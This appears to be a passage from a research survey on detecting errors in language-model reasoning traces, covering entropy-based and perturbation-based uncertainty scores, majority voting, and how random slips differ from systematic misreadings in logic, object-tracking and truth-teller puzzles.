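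The comparison with self-certainty favours the curve features, because their classifier learned on marked traces from the same model and task, while self-certainty needs no training. Many of the 30 features seem unnecessary. For Llama 3.1 on ProntoQA, the five features of next-token entropy alone reached 0.811, slightly more than all 30 together.

On arithmetic, the AUROC was as high as 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens, so a user could stop an unpromising trace early. But with one response per question, this early signal may reflect only how hard the question is, since the model may not have made its mistake yet.

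The paper is inconsistent about how uncertainty falls in correct and incorrect traces. According to its abstract, the fall is steeper and less linear in correct traces, but its discussion associates a steeper and more linear fall with incorrect ones. The detailed analysis mostly supports the abstract on steepness, since uncertainty fell less in incorrect traces for nearly all measures. Linearity depended on the model, with a more linear fall in correct traces for Llama 3.1 and in incorrect traces for the models trained to write long reasoning.

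Studies of mathematical reasoning also disagree about whether entropy falls faster in correct solutions. *ERR+* (2026) found a sharper drop in correct traces across several benchmarks. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions to AIME competition problems for two Qwen models. The paper explains this by arguing that token entropy measures confidence in the next token, not in the answer, so entropy can keep falling as a model continues a solution that is already wrong.

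### Whether the answer settles step by step

One way around this problem is to measure uncertainty about the answer itself at each step. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write one solution per problem and cut it into steps. After each step, the model completed the solution five times, using at most 150 tokens each time. Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers at each step and checked whether it ever rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

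Suppose a model solves a tracking puzzle in three steps. If its five completions split 3–2 after the first step, 4–1 after the second and 5–0 after the third, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.50 to 0. If they split 4–1, then 3–2, then 5–0, the entropy rises after the second step and the trace is flagged, even though the completions also agree by the end.

Solutions without a flag were right more often than flagged ones in all of Zhao's tests. The table gives accuracy in percent. The flag's AUROC can be calculated from these accuracies and the share of solutions flagged.

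| Model and problems | Not flagged | Flagged | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 68.8 | 46.8 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 72.3 | 37.6 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 GSM8K problems | 93.2 | 81.7 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 500 competition problems | 63.7 | 30.4 | 0.64 |

The flag is a fairly weak detector, even though the gaps in accuracy look large. On the first 300 problems, it caught 42 of the 111 wrong answers and also flagged 37 of the 189 right ones. Accuracy fell as the number of rises increased, from 51% with one rise to 29% with two or more. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no relation to correctness, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Zhao suggests that some wrong solutions settle quickly on one wrong answer, which also produces a large fall.

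Simpler methods did about as well on the 300 problems. Preferring shorter solutions gave an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.310, compared with 0.311 for the flag. When Zhao used agreement among three full samples to keep the same share of answers, 70.6% of the kept answers were right, compared with 68.8% for the flag. The three samples also used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem instead of 1,500.

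The size of the effect is also uncertain. The headline gap on the 300 problems is 22 percentage points, but three repeats with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points. Overall accuracy was 63% on those problems and about 90% on the full GSM8K set, so many of the errors in the smaller test may come from the setup rather than the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, reports that the token limit, the rule for splitting steps, the maximum number of steps and the definition of a correct outcome each change what the method measures. The temperature of the short completions also matters, and Zhao tested only arithmetic and mathematics.

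Zhao also converted the token probabilities at each step into a confidence score and found that its calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The scores were nearly constant at about 0.81, so the error is roughly the gap between 0.81 and the accuracy. Accuracy was 63% across all solutions, and if it was about 50% among those long enough to have an eighth step, that difference would explain the rise without the model becoming more overconfident as it wrote.

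### Why the first mistake matters most

To test whether a metric finds the wrong step, researchers need traces with marked mistakes. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduces an early set called BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 traces from Google's PaLM 2, including 300 for object tracking and 300 for logical deduction. At least three people read each of these 600 traces, and they agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. They marked only the first mistake because a later step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake, which makes it unclear whether to call the later step wrong.

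The same problem affects uncertainty metrics. Once Llama had written that Claire was left midfielder, "left" was the consistent final answer, and all three openings of the last sentence led to it. So the final answer can have a high probability because it agrees with the trace, even when the trace is wrong.

Steps after an error can look confident, but they don't always. Kang and colleagues argue that an early mistake lowers self-certainty in the steps after it, though they illustrate this with a single quadratic equation. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that entropy rises where the reasoning first fails and stays higher in the invalid parts that follow. One possible reason is that the model makes further mistakes. In the state-tracking traces of *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), 8.9% of the steps right after an error contained an error, compared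 with 3.1% of those after a correct step. Harder problems could also produce both more invalid steps and higher entropy throughout.

A trace can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Tyen and colleagues selected 255 traces with wrong answers and 45 with right ones for each of two puzzle types, logical deduction and object tracking. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from flawed reasoning. In object tracking, 260 traces contained a mistake, so the same was true of at least five right answers. A metric that detected every flawed step would therefore raise many false alarms if it were used to flag wrong answers in logical deduction, at least for a model like PaLM 2.

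Language models were poor at finding these mistakes by reading the trace in 2023, but they have since improved a great deal. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports the percentage of traces for which a model identified the exact location of the first mistake or correctly classified the trace as having none.

| Model | Logical deduction | Object tracking |
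|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.7 | 62.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.9 | 94.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 92.0 |
| o3 | 82.7 | 92.0 |

Part of the gap comes from how GPT-4 was prompted. When Tyen and colleagues had it check one step at a time, with written reasoning, it reached 90.7% on tracking. The traces have also been public since 2023, so they may be in newer models' training data. Even so, having a reasoning model reread a tracking trace is now a strong alternative to any score based on token probabilities.

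*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well token-probability scores separate right from wrong steps in mathematics, using three open models. The AUROC of token entropy was 0.61 to 0.72 on school arithmetic but 0.53 to 0.57 on undergraduate and Olympiad-level problems. Maximum probability and perplexity did about the same. Another model graded the steps, so some of the decline on harder problems may come from worse grading.

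### Scoring tokens by their sensitivity

Wen and colleagues propose a score designed to be unaffected by choices of wording. It measures how much a token's probability changes when they very slightly alter the embeddings of the tokens before it. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. The table shows the effect of adding a little random noise to the embeddings for the football puzzle.

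| Token | Original probability | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| "At" | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| "After" | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| "left" (wrong) | 0.773 | 0.696 |
| "right" (correct) | 0.222 | 0.295 |

The noise hardly affects the choice between "At" and "After", but it moves about 7 percentage points of probability from "left" to "right". Claire's final position depends on the earlier text much more than the opening of the last sentence does.

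The paper has two versions of the score. For the random version, Wen and colleagues add noise to all the embeddings 20 times and compute the variance of each token's log probability:

U_random(x_t) = Var[ln p(x_t | H + ε)]

Here x_t is the token at position t, H stands for the embeddings before it and ε for the noise. The adversarial version makes a single change, in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response:

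U_adversarial(x_t) = ln p(x_t | H) − ln p(x_t | Ĥ), where Ĥ = H − α · sgn(∇F)

F is the log probability of the whole response, and ∇F is its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each component, so every number in the embeddings moves by the same small amount α. A token gets a high score if this change makes its probability drop sharply.

A short calculation shows what the scores respond to. If only two tokens are plausible, with raw scores z₁ and z₂, a small change in the embeddings has this effect on the first one:

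Δ ln p₁ ≈ (1 − p₁) · Δ(z₁ − z₂)

The change is large only if the model assigns the alternative a substantial probability and the earlier text influences the choice. In the football puzzle, the gap between the raw scores of "left" and "right" shrinks by 0.39, while the gap between "At" and "After" changes by only 0.002. But a wrong word that the model assigns a probability of 99.9% gets a score near zero, because the factor 1 − p₁ is 0.001.

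The scores add little computing time. Llama took about 12.8 seconds to write a response on the researchers' hardware, and scoring it took another 0.9 seconds with the random version or 0.3 with the adversarial one. Both versions need access to the model's embeddings, and the adversarial version also needs its gradients, so neither works with a model that only returns text.

### How often the scores find the mistake

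For the logic test, Wen and colleagues drew puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles included logical deduction and object tracking with three and seven objects, the truth-teller task, and tasks on formal fallacies, navigation and schedules. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered at a temperature of 0.2, and the researchers kept 300 responses per model that contained a wrong step. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response. A person checked 180 of these marks, half of them on mathematics, and agreed with 94%.

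Each method then ranked the sentences of a response by uncertainty. For token-based scores, the table uses the highest score in each sentence. The table gives the share of responses in which the first wrong sentence ranked in the top 10% or 20%.

| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 20% | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 20% | Mistral, 10% | Mistral, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
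| NLL | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| NLL weighted by meaning | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Perturbed model weights | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Multi-sample graph | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Random perturbation | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Adversarial perturbation did best in every column. For Llama at the 10% level, it found the first wrong sentence more than twice as often as token entropy did. Its advantage was smaller for Qwen at the 20% level, where it led the meaning-weighted NLL by 0.57 to 0.54, a gap smaller than the margin of error of about 0.06. Results at a temperature of 0.5 were similar, but came from only 120 responses per setting.

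The multi-sample graph compares sentences across several responses and gives a high score to sentences that rarely recur. According to Wen and colleagues, it does poorly because it also flags the sentences after the first mistake. If only one response puts Claire at left midfielder, every later sentence that repeats this is also unusual.

Chance performance can exceed 10% or 20% at those levels, because the researchers always flagged at least one sentence. In a response with five sentences, one flagged sentence is 20% of the sentences. Token entropy's 0.18 for Llama at the 10% level may therefore be only slightly better than picking sentences at random. Even adversarial perturbation missed the first mistake in 58% of Llama's responses at that level.

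These figures also don't show whether the score can detect wrong answers, because every response in the test contained a mistake. Wen and colleagues designed the score to rank sentences within a response, and warn that scores may not be comparable across questions. They suggest using agreement among samples to select doubtful responses, and then perturbation to find the doubtful sentences in them.

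They tried this on 100 object tracking puzzles, the only one of the three puzzle types with separate results. When seven or fewer of the ten samples for a puzzle agreed, GPT-5.6 checked the flagged sentences in one response that gave the majority answer, and the original model then revised that response. With 10% of the sentences flagged, Llama's accuracy rose from 92% for the majority answer to 98% with adversarial perturbation and 97% with token entropy. Qwen's rose from 91% to 94% with perturbation but fell to 89% with entropy. These differences amount to a few puzzles, and GPT-5.6 is strong enough that much of the improvement may come from its feedback.

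Two examples from the paper show where the score works and where it fails. In a truth-teller puzzle, Llama first wrote, correctly, that Vernell was lying, but later wrote that Vernell was "telling the truth". The word "telling" had a probability of only 0.439, and perturbation flagged it. In a deduction puzzle with five vehicles, Qwen correctly placed the tractor second oldest and then listed it as second newest. The wrong word scored higher than its neighbours, but lower than several harmless words elsewhere in the response, including "ranking" and "Newest". Wen and colleagues call this a confident error.

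## How errors arise in the three kinds of puzzle

Comparing samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, so how well it works depends on how many errors are random slips and how many are consistent misreadings. We can first work out what the errors would look like if they were all random slips, then check where real models behave differently.

### Random slips

Suppose a puzzle takes m steps, and the model must track which of n states is current. In a truth-teller puzzle, the state is whether the current person lies, so n is 2. In a tracking puzzle with seven people, the state is who holds a particular object, so n is 7. At each step the model makes an error with probability ε, independently of the other steps, and an error leads to one of the n − 1 other states at random.

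Let q_k be the probability that the model has the right state after k steps. It has the right state after the next step if it had it before and doesn't slip, or if it had a wrong one and slips onto the right one by luck:

q_{k+1} = (1 − ε) · q_k + ε/(n − 1) · (1 − q_k)

Subtracting 1/n from both sides gives

q_{k+1} − 1/n = (1 − εn/(n − 1)) · (q_k − 1/n)

Each step therefore shrinks the gap between accuracy and chance by the same factor. The puzzle states the starting position, so q_0 is 1, and after m steps

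q_m = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · (1 − εn/(n − 1))^m

The table gives the resulting probabilities for a slip rate of 10% per step.

| Puzzle | Right, no slips | Right, slips cancel | Right in total | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller, 4 links | 0.656 | 0.049 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| Truth-teller, 7 links | 0.478 | 0.127 | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| Tracking, 7 people, 7 swaps | 0.478 | 0.024 | 0.503 | 0.083 |

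In truth-teller puzzles, any second mistake undoes the first, so with seven links, about a fifth of the right answers rest on reasoning with at least two mistakes. In puzzles with seven people, the fraction is only about a twentieth, because a second mistake rarely leads back to the right person.

A question from BIG-Bench Hard, reprinted in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), contains a chain of four statements. Shaunda lies, Fletcher says Shaunda lies, Jaymie says Fletcher lies, Millie says Jaymie lies, and Gwenn says Millie tells the truth. Gwenn tells the truth, but Mistral Large worked through the steps and answered that she does not. An error on any one of the four statements, or on any three, would produce this answer.

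Asking about a second person exposes some of the cancelled slips. The truth-teller puzzles in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) always ask about one person at the end of the chain and another well before it. In the four-link example, adding a question about the person in the middle would catch any pair of slips with one on each side of that person. The chance that cancelled slips go unnoticed would drop from 4.9% to 1.6%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* predicts that a mistake about the earlier person makes a mistake about the last one more likely. The same is true in the slip model. If four links separate the two people, the last answer is wrong 70% of the time after an early mistake and 30% of the time otherwise.

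### What a vote does to random slips

The most common answer among five samples is wrong about 31% of the time on the seven-link truth-teller puzzle. On the tracking puzzle it is wrong about 25% of the time, with ties broken at random, even though each tracking sample is less likely to be right. This is because the wrong truth-teller answers are all the same word, while the wrong tracking answers are spread over six people, so each one rarely gets more votes than the right answer.

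More samples help in both cases. With 25 samples, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time on the truth-teller puzzle and less than 1% of the time on the tracking puzzle. With 101 samples, the error rate on the truth-teller puzzle falls to about 2%. As long as the slip rate is below one half, the right answer stays more likely than any wrong one, however long the puzzle, so a vote over enough samples will find it. If a wrong answer still leads after a hundred samples, a systematic misreading is a more likely explanation than random slips.

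Some failures on logic puzzles vary between attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues took the small model they had trained to decline doubtful knights-and-knaves puzzles and asked it again whenever it declined, which raised accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Asking again would not have helped if the same obstacle had stopped the model every time. But this experiment covers only the puzzles the model declined, and a model that misreads a clue may give an answer instead of declining.

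### Misread clues

A systematic misreading can be treated as a step with a slip rate above one half. When the slip rate differs from link to link, the truth-teller formula becomes

q = ½ + ½ · (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂) … (1 − 2ε_m)

Suppose that three links each have a slip rate of 10%, but the fourth has an unusual wording that the model misreads 70% of the time. The chance of a right answer is then 40%, and taking more votes makes a wrong majority more likely. This happens because one link's slip rate exceeds one half, even though the average is only 25%. If two of the four links have the unusual wording, their misreadings often cancel and the chance of a right answer rises to 55%.

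In logical deduction, a misread clue changes which orders are possible. In the boat race from the first section, the Kestrel finished ahead of the Plover, the Tern finished last, the Swift finished second and the Heron finished behind the Plover. The table shows how misreading or skipping one clue affects the answer to who came third, if the model then reasons perfectly. Each order lists the boats' initials from first to last.

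| Mistake | Orders that remain | Third place |
|---|---|---|
| None | K S P H T | Plover |
| Heron ahead of the Plover | K S H P T, H S K P T | Heron or Kestrel |
| Kestrel behind the Plover | P S K H T, P S H K T | Kestrel or Heron |
| Swift second to last | K P H S T | Heron |
| Tern first | T S K P H | Kestrel |
| Heron clue skipped | K S P H T, K S H P T, H S K P T | Plover, Heron or Kestrel |

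The wrong answers all put the Heron or the Kestrel third, never the Swift or the Tern. Random errors would be spread evenly across all four boats.

Misreadings that leave a single order are the most dangerous for a vote. If a model places the Swift second to last in 60% of samples and otherwise makes no mistakes, the Heron beats the Plover, the right answer, by 60% to 40%. Now suppose it instead reverses the Heron clue in 60% of samples and picks one of the two remaining orders at random. The Plover still gets 40%, but it wins because the Heron and the Kestrel get only 30% each. Answer entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.09 in the second, so the wrong winner looks more certain than the right one. A model may also notice its mistake when two orders remain, because the puzzle should have only one solution, but it gets no such warning when one order remains.

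Other misreadings don't affect the answer. In a three-book question that *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* also reprints, the purple book is to the right of the blue one and the black book is second from the left. With three books, that is also second from the right, so a model that confuses the two directions in that clue still places the black book correctly. A mistake can also be harmless when it concerns an object that the question doesn't ask about. This may be why most of the right answers in the PaLM 2 deduction traces described earlier came from reasoning that contained a mistake.

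Tracking errors aren't uniform either. In the earlier example, Omar, Priya and Sam start with a key, a coin and a button, and the swaps are Omar with Priya, Priya with Sam, and Omar with Sam. If a model leaves out the first or the last swap, Priya still correctly ends up with the button. If it leaves out the middle swap, she ends up with the key. She ends up with the coin only if it leaves out both the first and the middle swap. The table compares a 10% chance of omitting each swap with a 10% chance of a random slip at each step.

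| What Priya holds | Omitted swaps | Random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Button (right) | 90% | 74% |
| Key | 9% | 13% |
| Coin | 1% | 13% |

Omissions cause fewer errors in this puzzle, but when they do cause one, the wrong answer is nearly always the same. A different kind of mistake, such as confusing left and right midfielder in the football example, would have its own most common wrong answer.

### Whether the slip rate stays constant

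The slip formula predicts how accuracy falls as puzzles get longer. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured accuracy on puzzles in which three people, holding an apple, a banana and nothing, swap what they hold. The models answered 50 questions for each number of swaps from zero to ten. The table gives accuracy when the prompt asked for written reasoning. The prediction for GPT-3.5 uses a slip rate of 16%, inferred from its accuracy after one swap.

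| Swaps | GPT-3.5, predicted | GPT-3.5, measured | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy falls to near chance much faster than a constant slip rate would predict. After two swaps, the gap between predicted and actual accuracy is about four standard errors, so it isn't noise. GPT-3.5 appears to fail when it has to use the result of the first swap to work out the second, whereas a single swap only requires reading one sentence. Llama 3 70B doesn't fit a constant slip rate either, since its accuracy rises between two and four swaps and then drops after eight, though with 50 questions per point some of this variation is noise. GPT-4o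 made almost no errors.

Rezaee and colleagues also replaced swaps with movements such as "five units to the left", and the models did better. The responses suggest that this was because the models collected all of one person's movements and added them up, ignoring their order. That works for sums but not for swaps, where the effect of each swap depends on the ones before it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumption that the error rate is constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the models had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The largest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

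To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models made a new mistake on turn 100, even when the researchers checked only whether the latest number had been added correctly. Larger models showed the same effect. Slips therefore aren't independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* likewise found a higher error rate right after a mistake in state-tracking traces. But when Qwen3 models wrote reasoning before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same however many errors the history contained.

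Majority voting helped only a little in these experiments, which is hard to reconcile with random slips. Independent slips would rarely produce the same wrong total, so two correct samples out of five would usually be enough to win. A vote among five samples would then be right 80% of the time even if each sample was right only 49% of the time. If the slip rate were constant, voting would make the longest task a model can do with 80% accuracy about three times as long. The small gain suggests either that the samples shared their errors or that accuracy fell too quickly with task length for a vote to help much. Sinha and colleagues describe their evidence on voting as preliminary.

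For strong reasoning models, random slips may be too rare to explain errors on short puzzles. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy. If its error rate was constant, it made about one slip per 10,000 steps and would get a puzzle with seven such steps wrong less than once in a thousand attempts. Swapping objects isn't the same as adding numbers, but if a model this reliable failed a seven-step puzzle repeatedly, the cause would have to be something other than random slips.

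### Answers without written steps

The slip model describes a sequence of steps, so it best suits models that write those steps down. When a model answers immediately, its errors follow a different pattern. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 33 models a history of swaps among four objects and looked for the number of swaps at which a model's accuracy fell to 50% or below.

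With reasoning switched off, this limit was 4 swaps for GPT-5.4 and 97 for Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning raised the limit in 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it, by a median factor of 4.6. For GPT-5.4, the limit rose to about 300, although the uncertainty interval is wide, from 8 to 950.

If a model slipped at a constant rate, its accuracy would decline gradually around the limit. For example, if Claude Opus 4.6 slipped often enough to reach 50% accuracy at 97 swaps, its accuracy would be about 68% at half as many swaps and 33% at twice as many. The limit would then be hard to locate, but the interval for this model's limit is only 93 to 99 swaps, which suggests that the model fails suddenly at a certain length.

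The models failed at combining the swaps, not at reading them or choosing an answer. Around and beyond the limit, they correctly named the people or places in the last swap in 89% of tests, and they correctly answered 96% of questions when the prompt gave them the final arrangement. Their tracking accuracy beyond the limit was 20%, compared with 25% for guessing. The failures weren't always random. Qwen3.6-35B named the object's starting location in 9 of 15 tests and never applied a single swap.

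In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models combine such changes internally. Each puzzle describes the contents of seven boxes, then lists changes in which objects are added, removed or moved. They trained simple classifiers to predict the contents of the boxes from a model's hidden states just before its answer. In CodeLlama-13B, the classifiers were nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box the question asked about (chance is 50%), but less than 30% accurate at identifying which box an object was in (chance is about 12%).

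The model apparently gathers the relevant sentences once it reaches the question, rather than updating a picture of all the boxes as it reads. Tang and colleagues also found that when a sentence removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed from every box. The original puzzles can't reveal this, because each object appears in only one box. The researchers therefore wrote puzzles in which removing an object from every box gives a wrong answer, and counted how often the models made that error.

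| Puzzle | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove an object from one of two boxes that contain it | 56% | 27% |
| Remove an object and put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

These errors come from the model's method, so we have no reason to expect them to average out over many samples. The model uses the same removal signal when an object moves, so similar errors might occur when an object leaves a person and later returns. But the study didn't test swaps between people, and the larger model almost never made the error when an object reappeared.

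Writing out the steps can fix such problems because the model can reread the text. Dai and Fan replaced part of a Gemma model's internal record of the last swap with the record from a different puzzle. This often changed the model's immediate answer to fit the other puzzle. With reasoning switched on, the model reread the written history and recovered the right answer in 38 of 39 cases.

### Parity and other shortcuts

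The parity of a sequence of swaps, meaning whether the number of swaps is even or odd, is easier to compute than the final order. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after a series of rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, layer by layer. Others first computed the parity, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the order among the rest. Which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and how its training began.

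Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In the models that used parity, the parity stayed right for longer sequences than the order did, so over that range of lengths their errors can't be spread evenly across the wrong orders. Three objects have six possible orders, three with each parity. If the parity is right but the order is wrong, only two orders remain, and both put every object in the wrong place. A question about any one object would then always get a wrong answer. A model that chose at random among all five wrong orders would place a given object correctly one time in five.

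In a truth-teller chain, the answer depends only on whether the number of "lies" statements is odd or even. A model could learn to count them without following the chain and still do well on the original puzzles. Li and colleagues did not test truth-teller puzzles, so this is a guess, but it suggests where to look for repeated errors.

The puzzle with Ines, Karl, Mona, Ravi and Pia has three "lies" statements. If we add a sixth person, Tess, who says that Mona lies, she has no effect on Pia, but a model that counts every such statement will count four and wrongly conclude in every sample that Pia tells the truth. The newer truth-teller tasks contain many statements like Tess's. Something similar could explain Mistral Large's answer about Gwenn. Counting the opening fact that Shaunda lies as one of the statements raises the total from three to four and changes the answer to no.

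The order in which a model works through the chain also matters. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) compared prompts for the truth-teller task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. With a prompt that only stated the rules of logic, the model scored 52%, and its reasoning was often circular. With a prompt that told it to find one certain fact and follow a single chain from there, it scored 90%. The puzzles had the same number of links in both cases, so the slip rate per link can't be fixed for a given model.

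### What follows from a lie

A knights-and-knaves puzzle gives no starting fact, so the solver has to consider what would follow if a statement were false. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) introduced 2,400 such puzzles and had people sort the errors in 360 responses from Llama 3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model made many kinds of mistake and often misunderstood what it means to lie. The 70-billion-parameter model mostly went wrong when working out what a possibly false statement implies.

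In an example from the paper, Pinky, who lies, says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. The statement as a whole is false, but one half can still be true, and in this puzzle Greeny is a knight. A model that negates both halves will wrongly label Greeny a knave. If it always handles "and" this way, it will repeat the error in every sample and in every puzzle with a similar statement.

Accuracy also fell quickly as the puzzles grew. On puzzles that used simple accusations and "and" statements, Llama 3 70B, given eight worked examples, solved 60% of those with three characters, 26% with four and about 20% with five or six. Current models do far better, but this type of mistake is still worth testing for because an agreement score could miss it.

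Circular statements cause another systematic error. If two people each say that the other tells the truth, both could be truthful or both could be lying, so the statements are consistent but don't show which. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) reports that language models tend to call these statements contradictory. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* deliberately includes such circles. A third person may say that the two either both lie or both tell the truth. This is true in either case, so the solver can conclude that the third person is truthful and continue. A model that treats the circle as a contradiction may stop there or draw a wrong conclusion about the third person.

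### Where constraint puzzles go wrong

Error rates on logic grids rise sharply with grid size. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) gives error rates of 8.5% for small grids, 11.2% for medium, 21.7% for large and 79.6% for the largest. Even one more attribute can lower accuracy substantially. In one set of results, accuracy on five-house grids fell from 28 out of 29 with three attributes to 21 out of 31 with four.

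Most of the wrong answers passed the paper's consistency test, so checking for contradictions would miss many of them. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a complete answer that satisfied every clue would be right. The wrong answers that passed must therefore have been incomplete, or the test must have been less strict than the clues. In either case, the errors were not random arrangements, which would almost always break some clue.

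The number of steps in the slip model is also hard to define for these puzzles. *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (2024) examined five models' reasoning on 274 grids and found that many steps, including more than 55% of Gemini Pro's, only repeated clues or facts from the puzzle. Such a step can contain a misread clue but not a faulty deduction, so a long trace doesn't necessarily mean many chances for a logical slip.

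Models sometimes add constraints that the puzzle doesn't contain. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models on graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours. The models often reasoned about links that weren't in the prompt. These invented links seemed to account for a significant share of every model's wrong answers, and for the vast majority of some models' wrong answers.

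GPT-4 made a related error when it checked finished colourings, according to *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). It typically claimed that two unlinked points of the same colour were linked. The choice of points depended on the colouring, so the invented links weren't random either. An invented link could survive a majority vote only if most samples invented the same link or reached the same wrong answer through different ones, and neither paper's main findings show how often that happens.

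A model can also reason soundly and still give the wrong final answer. *AutoLogi* (2025), a set of automatically generated logic puzzles, includes cases in which a model's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. Because this kind of error comes after the reasoning steps, samples could agree on every step but disagree about the answer, and comparing their intermediate results would not reveal the error.

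Having the model write a program can help separate slips from misreadings. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o did well on hard tracking puzzles when it wrote Python code, and on logical deduction when it wrote the clues in a formal language for a constraint solver. The computer then carries out the swaps or searches the possible orders without slips, so if the program runs but gives a wrong answer, the model must have translated the puzzle wrongly. However, most of the models in the study did better in ordinary language than with programs, especially on difficult tasks.

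## Measured differences between kinds of reasoning task

If errors arise differently in logical deduction, object tracking and truth-teller puzzles, a metric that works on one kind may fail on another. No published study seems to have tested the same metrics separately on all three. Direct results exist for object tracking, and several studies compare other kinds of task, but those tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. Either difference can change a metric's AUROC even when the reasoning is the same.

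### Direct results on object tracking

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* covers the BIG-Bench Hard tracking task, competition problems from MATH-500, GPQA science questions, and causal claims that the model has to accept, reject or decline to judge. Five models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.3. To test whether error-detection scores depend on the reasoning or only on the final answer, the researchers edited the responses before scoring them. In one version they replaced every final answer with the correct one, and in another they deleted the lines that state the answer. Responses that were originally wrong still counted as wrong.

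The table gives AUROC on the tracking puzzles after the deletion, and the five-model averages for tracking and MATH-500. RACE combines the consistency of the reasoning across samples with uncertainty about the answer. TRACT, the paper's own score, uses surface features such as hedging words, step lengths and shared vocabulary.

| Score | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3-70B | Nemotron-30B | Nova Pro | Tracking average | MATH-500 average |
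|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contradiction | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| RACE | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| TRACT | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Non-contradiction and embedding similarity detect errors at close to chance level on tracking tasks but moderately well on mathematics. This may be partly because right and wrong tracking traces mention the same people and objects, as in the responses about the coin and the cups, while a wrong mathematics solution often contains different numbers and formulas from a correct one.

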